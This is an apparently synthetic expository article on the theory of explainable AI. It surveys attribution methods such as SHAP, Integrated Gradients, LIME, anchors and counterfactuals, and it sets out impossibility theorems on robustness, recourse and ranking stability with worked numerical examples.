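# Provable guarantees and fundamental limits of explainable AI

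## What explanation methods output and what a guarantee about them would say

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the part of machine learning that tries to show people how a trained model behaves and why it produces its outputs. Much of the field works on post-hoc explanations, in which developers train a model for accuracy and a separate procedure then summarises some aspect of it for a doctor, a loan applicant or an auditor. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast these with interpretable models, whose designers keep the decision rule small enough for a person to read. Nobody knows how to build large language models and many other current systems that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. The law adds to the demand for explanations, because the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable deployers to interpret the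 output, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

Most post-hoc methods come with no proof that their output is reliable. A small theoretical literature covers what one can prove about them, and for which models.

### The model as a function

Theorists treat a trained model as a fixed function $f$. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and its output $f(x)$ is a number. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a score, and the bank approves applicants who score above zero. The person who wants an explanation does not know $f$ but usually knows something about it, such as that it is a decision tree with at most ten levels of questions. The model class is the set of all functions that fit this knowledge. Inputs are drawn at random from some distribution, which matters whenever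 a method averages over inputs.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe a post-hoc explanation as a statistic of the model's function $f$. An explanation compresses the function, a distribution and an input $x_0$ into a short vector, just as the mean compresses a dataset into one number. The model's error rate also fits this description, so the mathematical form alone does not make something an explanation. Some methods need more than $f$ itself. Circuits, for example, are parts of a network that researchers claim produce a behaviour by themselves, and they depend on the network's internal structure.

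### Six ways to explain one output

The gradient is the simplest local explanation, which is one that explains the output at or near a single input $x_0$. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves slightly away from $x_0$. The gradient is zero wherever the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

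Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image. It sums the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and scales the result by the distance that each feature covers:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With baseline 0, the flat network above gets a score of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

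SHAP also gives each feature a number. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the features are the players. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x_0$ and the others vary at random. The score of feature $i$ is

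$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the average output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Take the logical AND of two features, each an independent fair coin flip with values 0 and 1, and explain the output 1 at the input (1,1). With nothing fixed, the average output is 1/4, since one of four equally likely inputs gives 1. Fixing either feature at 1 raises the average to 1/2, and fixing both raises it to 1. So the first feature adds 1/4 when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes second. Both orders count equally:

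$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac38$$

By symmetry, the second feature also scores 3/8. The scores sum to 3/4, which is the output minus its average, so SHAP satisfies completeness too. Both methods are also linear, so if $f$ is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use the same example with the output multiplied by 80. In their tree, a patient with both fever and cough has a risk score of 80, compared with an expected score of 20, and SHAP gives each symptom 30 of the 60 extra points. They asked 34 people recruited online how they would divide the 60 points, and an equal split was the most common choice.

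The phrase "vary at random" can mean two things. Lundberg and Lee define $v$ by a conditional expectation, in which the free features follow their distribution given the fixed ones, and then often approximate it by treating the features as independent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the widespread interventional version, which draws the free features from their ordinary distribution regardless of the fixed ones. The two versions agree for two independent coins. But suppose that $f(x)=x_1$ and the second feature is always a copy of the first. At (1,1), the conditional version gives 1/4 to each feature, even though $f$ does not depend on the second, while the interventional version gives 1/2 to the first and 0 to the second. A theorem about one version therefore does not necessarily hold for the other.

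*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simpler one. LIME randomly removes parts of the input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear function with few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and shows the user the function's coefficients.

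The same three researchers later proposed anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies, and it is reported with its precision. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as that input, while coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. One example in *Anchors*, for a model that classifies film reviews, is the rule that a sentence containing both "not" and "bad" is labeled positive.

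A counterfactual explanation is an alternative input that gets a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a bank loan at an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted at £45,000. Ideally, the alternative is the input closest to the original that changes the decision. Günther and colleagues note that in practice a heuristic search finds some input with a different label, with no guarantee that it is the nearest.

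The AND function is small enough to run through all six by hand.

| Method | Result for AND at (1,1) | Choices behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | AND extended to fractions as the product $x_1x_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | Same extension, baseline (0,0) |
| SHAP | 3/8 and 3/8 | Independent fair coins |
| Linear fit in the manner of LIME | 1/2 and 1/2 | Equal weight on all four inputs, with an intercept |
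| Anchor | "Both features are 1", precision 1, coverage 1/4 | Independent fair coins |
| Counterfactual | (0,1) or (1,0) | Distance counts the features changed |

Every entry is correct, but the numbers differ because each method measures something different. Other choices would also change the numbers. For instance, giving more weight to inputs near (1,1) pushes the linear coefficients up towards 1.

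### The parts of a guarantee

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME as a technique that explains any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner". "Faithful" is so broad that it is hard to say what would refute this claim, though the LIME paper does define a loss function that measures how badly LIME's simpler stand-in fits the classifier. It also concedes that a model which is highly nonlinear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that if the model is linear, the average coefficients LIME returns for tabular data are proportional to the model's partial derivatives at the input. A single linear model with other average coefficients would refute this result. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that changing one of LIME's parameters can make important features disappear from the explanation,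 and that the fitting error does not in general shrink to zero.

A guarantee in the strict sense is a property proved under stated assumptions. Anchors come closer to providing one than most explanation methods do, so they illustrate its parts well.

Someone has to define the property first, independently of the algorithm. Haufe and colleagues complain that this rarely happens. They observe that the LIME paper does not define which features are correct to highlight, so the algorithm defines the problem it solves. For anchors, the property is that at least a share $\tau$ of the inputs that satisfy the rule get the same label as the original input, with $\tau$ set to 0.95 in the paper's examples.

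Guarantees also differ in the class of models they cover. The anchor bound holds for any classifier, whereas Garreau and von Luxburg's result on partial derivatives holds only for linear models. A guarantee that covers a wider class is more useful but harder to obtain.

The data distribution behind a guarantee is easy to overlook. An anchor's precision, for example, is a share of inputs drawn from a perturbation distribution that the explainer chooses. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, they keep the patches named in the rule and superimpose another image on the rest, which they themselves call quite unrealistic. A precision of 95% then describes these composite images and may not hold for ordinary photographs.

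Access means what the explainer can see of the model. Anchors only requires submitting inputs and reading the labels. Integrated Gradients requires derivatives, which an outside auditor may not have. A rejected loan applicant typically has one decision and one explanation, and cannot query the model again.

Error and confidence are separate allowances. The anchor algorithm aims for

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

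where $A$ is the rule. Even when all goes well, up to 5% of the inputs under the rule may get another label; that is the error. The quantity $\delta$ is the chance that the random samples misled the algorithm and the true precision lies below $\tau$.

Finally, an explanation method is usable only if it runs in a reasonable time. The anchor algorithm doesn't fix the number of model calls in advance, but samples until its confidence bounds are tight enough to select an anchor. Applying the SHAP formula directly to 100 features requires a sum over $2^{99}$ subsets per feature, which is more than $10^{29}$. Lundberg and colleagues avoided this sum by restricting the model class to ensembles of decision trees. Their exact algorithm for these models has a running time that grows only with the number of trees, their leaves and the square of their depth. It explained a prediction by 1,000 trees of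 depth 10 over 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

### Computed correctly, true of the model, and enough for the conclusion

Much confusion about explanations comes from failing to distinguish whether the computer calculated the explanation correctly, whether the explanation is true of the model, and whether the user's conclusion follows from the explanation.

Correct calculation is the easiest to check. In practice Integrated Gradients replaces the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to compare the total of the scores with $f(x)-f(x')$ and to use more steps if the two differ. This check detects only a coarse approximation, because completeness holds for every model. A theorem in *GLIME* (2023) also concerns only calculation. It gives a number of samples that suffices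 for LIME's coefficients to lie within $\epsilon$ of their limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound contains a factor of $2^{4d}$, about a trillion for ten features, and even a user who drew enough samples would learn only approximately what LIME returns with unlimited sampling. The theorem does not show whether that limit describes the model well. Günther and colleagues assume that the user receives the exact SHAP values, so the failures they prove cannot come from errors in calculation.

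An explanation can be computed correctly and still misdescribe the model. The best linear fit to AND under the weights in the table has an intercept of −1/4, so at (1,1) it predicts 3/4 where the function gives 1. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), study an auditor who tests for this kind of mismatch by comparing local explanations with the model's outputs in the regions they cover. They stress that passing such an audit is not sufficient for trusting an explainer. Günther and colleagues give the extreme example of an "explanation" that repeats the model's prediction, which is perfectly faithful but gives the user no new information. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise call faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient.

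The user must still draw a conclusion from the explanation, and even a correct explanation can lead to a wrong one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this step as a hypothesis test in which the user must answer a specific question about how the model behaves near $x_0$ from the attribution scores alone. The paper cites an analysis of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

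That inference can fail with only two coin-flip features. Let the output be 3 at (0,0), 0 at (0,1) and (1,0), and 1 at (1,1). At (1,1), the average output is 1 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with either feature fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Each feature therefore adds −1/2 when fixed first and +1/2 when fixed second, so its score is 0. Yet switching off either feature changes the output from 1 to 0. A positive score doesn't guarantee that switching off the feature changes the output, either. For AND at the input (1,0), the first feature scores 1/8, although switching it off leaves the output at 0. SHAP averages over inputs far from the one in question, while the user in these examples wants to know the effect of a single change.

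Bordt and colleagues would say that such scores lack an interpretation, meaning a clear link between the formula and an intuitive question. They consider attribution methods worse off than the p-value, which has a valid meaning even though scientists often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. They argue that the many attribution methods are all presented as measuring which features are important but give very different answers, so they cannot all formalise the same idea. They view counterfactuals and anchors more favourably because it is clear which questions each can answer.

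The applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough cannot infer that £50,000 would also have been, unless the model's score never falls as income rises. The counterfactual also does not show that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues warn that a change that alters a model's output may not alter the real-world outcome the model predicts.

### Where the research programme came from

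Individual theorems about explanation methods date back to the axioms behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients and the 2020 analysis of LIME, but the call for guarantees as a research programme is more recent. Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, set it out in *Theoretical guarantees for explainable AI?*, a 2023 workshop talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. She argued that explanations can increase trust in machine learning only if they are trustworthy themselves, so researchers should be able to prove strong guarantees about them. She added that such guarantees might be difficult to achieve in the interesting cases.

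The German Research Foundation then funded a Tübingen research project with nearly the same title. According to the University of Tübingen, the project runs from October 2025 to September 2028 and aims to prove guarantees for feature attribution methods and find out which assumptions those guarantees require. The foundation's project record lists two reasons for wanting proofs: high-risk uses in which the law demands transparency, and scientific work in which researchers use a model to learn about nature.

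On 2 December 2025, ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, held a workshop in Copenhagen on the theory of explainable AI. The organisers wanted a theory of which methods can be used to answer which questions, and under what assumptions. They invited impossibility results and counterexamples as well as positive guarantees, for any kind of explanation, including explanations of a network's internal workings.

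### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can support a method with a theorem or with a certified computation. A theorem covers every model in its class, including models nobody has trained yet, as long as its assumptions hold. In a certified computation, software proves a property of only one trained network at one input, for example that certain pixels determine the label whatever values the other pixels take.

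Experiments can supply a known answer where proofs are out of reach. Researchers generate the data themselves, so they know which features carry the signal and can check whether a method picks them out. How far the result carries over to natural data has to be tested separately. Researchers can also score methods on ordinary trained models, which avoids artificial data but gives them no known answer to check against. They commonly alter the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how far the output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this approach in 2017, since the output may drop only because the network never saw such images in training. Surveys, such as the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues of 617 papers and 34 researchers and practitioners, record how people choose and check explanations but don't test whether any particular explanation is correct.

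## Theorems on requirements that cannot all be met

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a trained model, so they usually can't check a method's answers against it. In the axiomatic approach, theorists instead list properties that a good explanation should have, called axioms, and prove which methods satisfy all of them. If only one method does, the axioms are an argument for using it. If no method does, researchers have to give up at least one axiom.

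### The Shapley uniqueness theorem

SHAP owes much of its appeal to a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in game theory in 1953. The theorem holds for any value function $v$ that gives each set $S$ of features a number $v(S)$, such as SHAP's average output with the features in $S$ fixed. There are four axioms:

- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the scores add up to the value of all the features together minus the value of the empty set.
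- The null-feature axiom: a feature that never changes the value of any set it joins scores 0.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Only Shapley's formula satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by starting with simple value functions, which equal 1 when every feature in a group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The null-feature axiom gives 0 to every feature outside the group. Symmetry and completeness then give each member $1/|T|$. Any other value function, once shifted so that the empty set is worth 0, can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these simple functions, so linearity determines its scores too.

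The AND function with two fair coins illustrates the proof. After subtracting the average output of 1/4, each feature alone is worth 1/4 and the pair is worth 3/4. These values are the sum of the simple functions for the first feature, the second feature and the pair, each multiplied by 1/4. The first feature therefore gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, as before.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list of axioms for SHAP. They kept completeness, which they called local accuracy, and added consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set. Their third axiom, missingness, gives absent features a score of 0. A later thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), proves uniqueness with a restricted form of symmetry as a fourth condition.

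The argument for the Shapley value depends on accepting all of its axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that dropping symmetry, linearity or the null-feature axiom allows other ways of dividing the total. Symmetry is a plausible axiom to drop, because when one feature causes another, a user may want the cause to get the credit even though the two carry the same information. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) allows this by averaging only over some orderings of the features, such as those in which causes come before their effects. The scores then depend on how much the user knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

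### Why uniqueness does not settle what the scores mean

The theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v$, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this choice remains open. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several choices in use and argues that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless for this purpose because they give very different results.

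They mainly object that the axioms hold for $v$ but may fail for the model. Conditional SHAP can therefore give large credit to a feature that the model ignores, like the copied coin earlier. In one example, the model is $f(x,y)=y^2$, and the data consist almost entirely of the points (1,1) and (1,2), with a very rare third point at (5,5). At (5,5), fixing either feature leaves only that point to average over, so the first feature in each ordering gets all the credit. The output there is 25 and the average is about 2.5, so $x$ and $y$ each get half the difference, about 11.25.

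The same thing happens on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the model ignored seven of them. Conditional SHAP still gave those seven features nonzero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made every value unique, and then all ten features got identical scores. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with the values of a fixed baseline input. Ignored features then score 0, but the user has to choose and defend a baseline.

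Interventional SHAP also gives 0 to ignored features, but it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur in the data. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They also show that conditional scores depend on which features the user decides to count. In the AND example, suppose the dataset also contains an exact copy of the second feature. The model's behaviour on the data stays the same, but the first feature's score rises from 3/8 to 5/12, while the second feature and its copy get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together.

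Even with independent features and an agreed $v$, the scores may not answer the question being asked, as the earlier coin-flip examples showed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that both failures can occur at once, with a nonzero score for a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction and a score of 0 for a relevant one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for some questions about rich model classes, users of any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing.

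### Advice that changes a decision must sometimes jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, start from what a user wants to do. Someone who gets a bad decision wants recourse, meaning a change to the input that is within their power and leads to a better decision. The paper assumes that a user can move their input $x$ by at most a distance $\delta$. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, wherever recourse exists, the scores point towards it:

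$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0$$

where $y$ is an input within reach that gives the user what they want. This is a lenient requirement. The length of the vector doesn't matter, any successful direction will do, and the scores can be anything at all for users who have no recourse.

The second requirement is robustness, which here means that $\varphi$ is continuous. Similar applicants should get similar advice, so a tiny change in the input shouldn't make the scores jump.

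Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any $\delta>0$ and almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements. A one-feature example illustrates why. Suppose the model $f(x)=|x|-1$ accepts an applicant when $f(x)\ge 0$, that is, when $x\le -1$ or $x\ge 1$, and applicants can change $x$ by at most 1.

1. An applicant at −0.3 can reach −1 but not 1, so the score there must be negative. The same is true everywhere between −1 and 0.
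2. Between 0 and 1, applicants can reach only 1, so the score must be positive.
3. A continuous score that is negative just to the left of 0 and positive just to the right of it equals zero at 0.
4. But an applicant at exactly 0 can reach both −1 and 1, so the score there must point to one of them and cannot be zero.

The proof makes no assumption about how the method computes its scores, so it also rules out methods that nobody has invented yet.

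SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients fail in different ways. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the input and is always continuous. For $f(x)=x^2$, its score is $2x$, which is zero at $x=0$, although a user who wants a higher output could move in either direction. Fokkema and colleagues also give a counterexample for Integrated Gradients, with $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$, a baseline of 0 and a user who wants a lower output. The score is negative on both sides of the peak, so a user to the right of the peak who follows it moves left and raises the output. This example is less damaging to the method, because a negative Integrated Gradients score means that the feature lowered the output relative to the baseline. It misleads only people who read it as a direction to move in.

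The paper also tests a model that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave every pixel a score of zero, even though darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable. SHAP gave all pixels barely noticeable negative scores, and one version of LIME gave them all large positive scores.

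Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because the user wants recourse. Counterfactual explanations that return the nearest accepted input already lack continuity. In the example above, applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 get opposite recommendations, which may be hard to justify to two nearly identical people. Another option is to list every direction that works instead of giving a single answer. The applicant at 0 would then see both directions and have to choose.

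A bank could also restrict the model so that the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves without jumps as $x$ changes, so both requirements hold. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a single quadratic feature can make the requirements conflict again.

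### One number per feature is too few

A gradient shows how the output responds to small changes in the input, while a complete attribution accounts for the size of the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that a saliency map, which has one number per input feature, cannot in general do both.

They consider piecewise-linear models, which include many neural networks. Such a model divides the input space into regions and is a linear function $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ within each one. Their version of the gradient's property is weak dependence on the input, which means that within a region the map depends only on $w$ and $b$. Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one. It requires that the output can be worked out from the map and the input, but the scores don't have to add up to a particular value.

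With $D$ features, the linear function in a region has $D$ weights $w$ and one bias $b$, but the map has only $D$ numbers, so two different linear functions must share a map. They give different outputs somewhere in the region, yet anyone working from the map and the input would compute the same output for both. This argument requires the map to vary continuously with $w$ and $b$, which the paper does not state. Without that condition, a map could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits. Such a map would be too hard to read to be useful, so adding the condition weakens the theorem only slightly.

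Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret give a model that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. With baseline (0,0), the scores are (10, 6) at (4,4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5,1.5). The second feature scores higher at (1.5,1.5), although the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature at both points. The scores at (1.5,1.5) mostly reflect the part of the path from the baseline where both features are at most 1.

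Which property to drop depends on what the user wants to know. A user who wants to know the effect of a small change can use the gradient, but it doesn't account for the output's size, since adding 100 to every output would leave the gradient unchanged. If the user instead wants to divide up the output, they can keep completeness, but the scores will then depend on the route from the baseline.

Srinivas and Fleuret drop the limit of one number per feature. Their full-gradient representation adds a score for every bias in the network, and for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, all the terms add up exactly to the output. But a large network has too many biases to inspect one by one, so they merge the scores into a single saliency map called FullGrad, and the theorem applies to that map.

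### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a sampling version of SHAP, all fit a simple function $g$ to the model near the input. The methods differ in how they draw the nearby points and how they measure the error of the fit. For instance, LIME switches features on and off, while SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise and matches gradients.

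The paper then proves what it calls a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of simple functions, and let

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

where $\ell$ is the misfit at a point. This is the worst misfit of the best simple function over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst misfit is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. The proof is short. By the definition of $d$, every function in $\mathcal G$ has some point where it misses by at least that much, and any neighbourhood containing the point will do.

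If $f(x)=|x|$ for inputs between −1 and 1, and explanations have the form $g(x)=wx$, then every explanation is wrong by at least 1 at −1 or at 1. For example, $g(x)=x$ is exact for every positive input but wrong by 2 at −1.

The requirement to drop here is that one explanation work for all neighbourhoods. Little is lost, since a user who wants to know about small changes does not need the explanation to hold far away. The theorem also does not show that the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone. It is vacuous when the model itself belongs to $\mathcal G$, because $d$ is then zero.

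Han and colleagues use that special case to choose between methods. They argue that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model's weights. In a test with a linear model of life expectancy, the gradient and SmoothGrad did so, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues consider this a failure for continuous data, but the product correctly measures a different quantity, which is how much the feature adds compared with a value of zero.

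Their last experiment shows that a benchmark's design partly determines which explanation method does best. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important to a neural network's output and measured how much the output changed. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the experiment set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise instead.

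### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The theorems so far concern a single model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens when a developer retrains the model with a different random seed. They consider rankings of features by overall importance $\varphi_j(f)$, such as the average absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ across a dataset. Correlated features can substitute for each other, so the model from one training run may rely mostly on income and the model from the next mostly on the ratio of debt to income.

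The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, the property requires two models $f$ and $f'$ in the class with

$$\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)\quad\text{and}\quad\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f').$$

A feature ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ is more important in that model. It is stable if it is the same for all models, and complete if it has no ties. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up to the output.) Under the Rashomon property, no ranking is faithful, stable and complete.

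The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so the ranking is not faithful to $f'$.

Under the paper's definition, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because faithfulness to $f$ requires $j$ above $k$ and faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k$ above $j$. The paper's description of this as a choice of any two out of three is therefore not quite right. A tie doesn't help, because it doesn't rank the more important feature higher. Allowing ties resolves the conflict only if faithfulness is weakened to mean that the ranking never puts the less important feature first.

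Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The main theorem needs only the Rashomon property. The wider project has 305 theorems and 16 further axioms, and the formalization exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of those axioms. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but the axioms may still describe real models poorly. For boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, the axioms imply that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues call such formulas order-of-magnitude predictions.

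Developers can give up stability and explain the one model they use. This is the right choice for explaining a rejection to an applicant, because the rejection came from that model. Scientists who want to know which features matter in general have more reason to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH for this purpose. It trains many models, averages each feature's importance across them and reports a tie when the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. In simulations with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced how often pairs of features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that the full procedure raised a stability score from 0.34 to 0.93 on a breast cancer dataset, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices.

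Averaging requires training 25 models, and the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the deployed model. The paper claims that every method either explains single models or averages over several and reports ties, but this leaves out methods that report probabilities, confidence intervals or sets of rankings. For example, reporting that income ranks above debt in 60% of training runs would lose less information than reporting a tie.

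### How often real models run into these conflicts

One function for which the requirements cannot all be met is enough to prove them inconsistent, so the theorems don't show how common such functions are. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise for most non-trivial models, because it already arises for simple quadratic functions, but they don't count cases. When the user only wants to be accepted and faces no other constraints, the inputs with more than one nearest accepted point have zero volume. However, everyone close to such an input has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, and the number of people affected depends on the model and the data.

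Caraker and colleagues tried to measure how common their conflict is. Correlation alone doesn't cause it. In simulations where one feature had three times the effect of the other, the ranking never flipped, even at a correlation of 0.95. For smaller differences, the paper's results are inconsistent. At a correlation of 0.9 and with effects that differed by 0.2, the ranking flipped in 48% of cases in one experiment and never in another.

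They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had its less common order in three or more of the 20 models. They call this figure a conservative lower bound, since 20 models are too few to detect many of the unstable pairs. However, a single pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, and a pair can reach the three-model threshold by chance. By their calculation, a pair that reverses in only 5% of training runs has a 7.5% chance of reaching it, so a dataset with a hundred such pairs would very probably count as unstable. This may partly explain why the share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

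## Theorems on what attribution scores reveal about a model

Attribution scores can satisfy all the axioms behind a method and still not support the conclusion a user draws from them, such as that a higher income would help their application. Bilodeau and colleagues treat drawing such a conclusion as a hypothesis test, which lets them prove limits on how well any user can do it.

### Inference from scores as a hypothesis test

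For a given input $x$ and feature, a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves as the feature varies within a neighbourhood of its current value. For example, $H_0$ might be that the output rises with the feature throughout the neighbourhood, and $H_1$ that it falls. Each hypothesis is the set of models in the model class that behave in the stated way.

The user knows the input, the baseline and the model class, but sees nothing of the model $f$ except its scores $\Phi(f,x)$. A test is any rule $h$ that turns these scores into a probability of choosing $H_1$. Its quality depends on two numbers:

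$$\mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_1}h\bigl(\Phi(f,x)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_0}\Bigl[1-h\bigl(\Phi(f,x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing $H_1$, and specificity is the probability of correctly choosing $H_0$. Each is the worst case over all models that fit that hypothesis. For a perfect test, both equal 1. A user who ignores the attribution scores and picks $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which sum to 1. The scores are useful in this sense only if some test based on them achieves a sum above 1.

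The main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The proof also needs some room away from the input. The baseline must put some probability outside the neighbourhood, so that the model's values there affect the average. The model class must be rich enough to contain models that behave in either way near $x$ and take freely chosen values elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, every test satisfies

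$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

No rule for reading the scores, however clever, has a better worst case than guessing.

### Different models with the same score

The proof constructs two models with identical scores, one for each hypothesis. A test uses only the scores, so it outputs $H_1$ with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$.

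A single feature is enough to build such a pair. Let the baseline be uniform on $(-1,1)$ and the input be $x=0.1$. By completeness, the feature's score equals the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. The model $f(x)=x$ has an average output of 0, so the feature's score is 0.1.

Now take a model that equals $-x$ between −0.1 and 0.3 and has a constant value $c$ everywhere else. The constant part covers 80% of the baseline, so the average output is $0.8c-0.02$. The output at 0.1 is −0.1, which gives a score of

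$$-0.1-(0.8c-0.02)=-0.08-0.8c.$$

With $c=-0.225$, the average is −0.2 and the score is 0.1, the same as before. Near the input, however, this model falls as fast as the other one rises. It jumps at −0.1 and 0.3, but replacing the jumps with short line segments would make it continuous, and a slight change to $c$ would restore the average. A small ReLU network can represent the resulting function exactly.

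The formula also shows that a suitable choice of $c$ gives the falling model any desired score, not just 0.1, so the user can't treat large scores as safer than small ones. If the outputs are known to lie between −1 and 1, however, this particular construction can't produce a score above 0.72.

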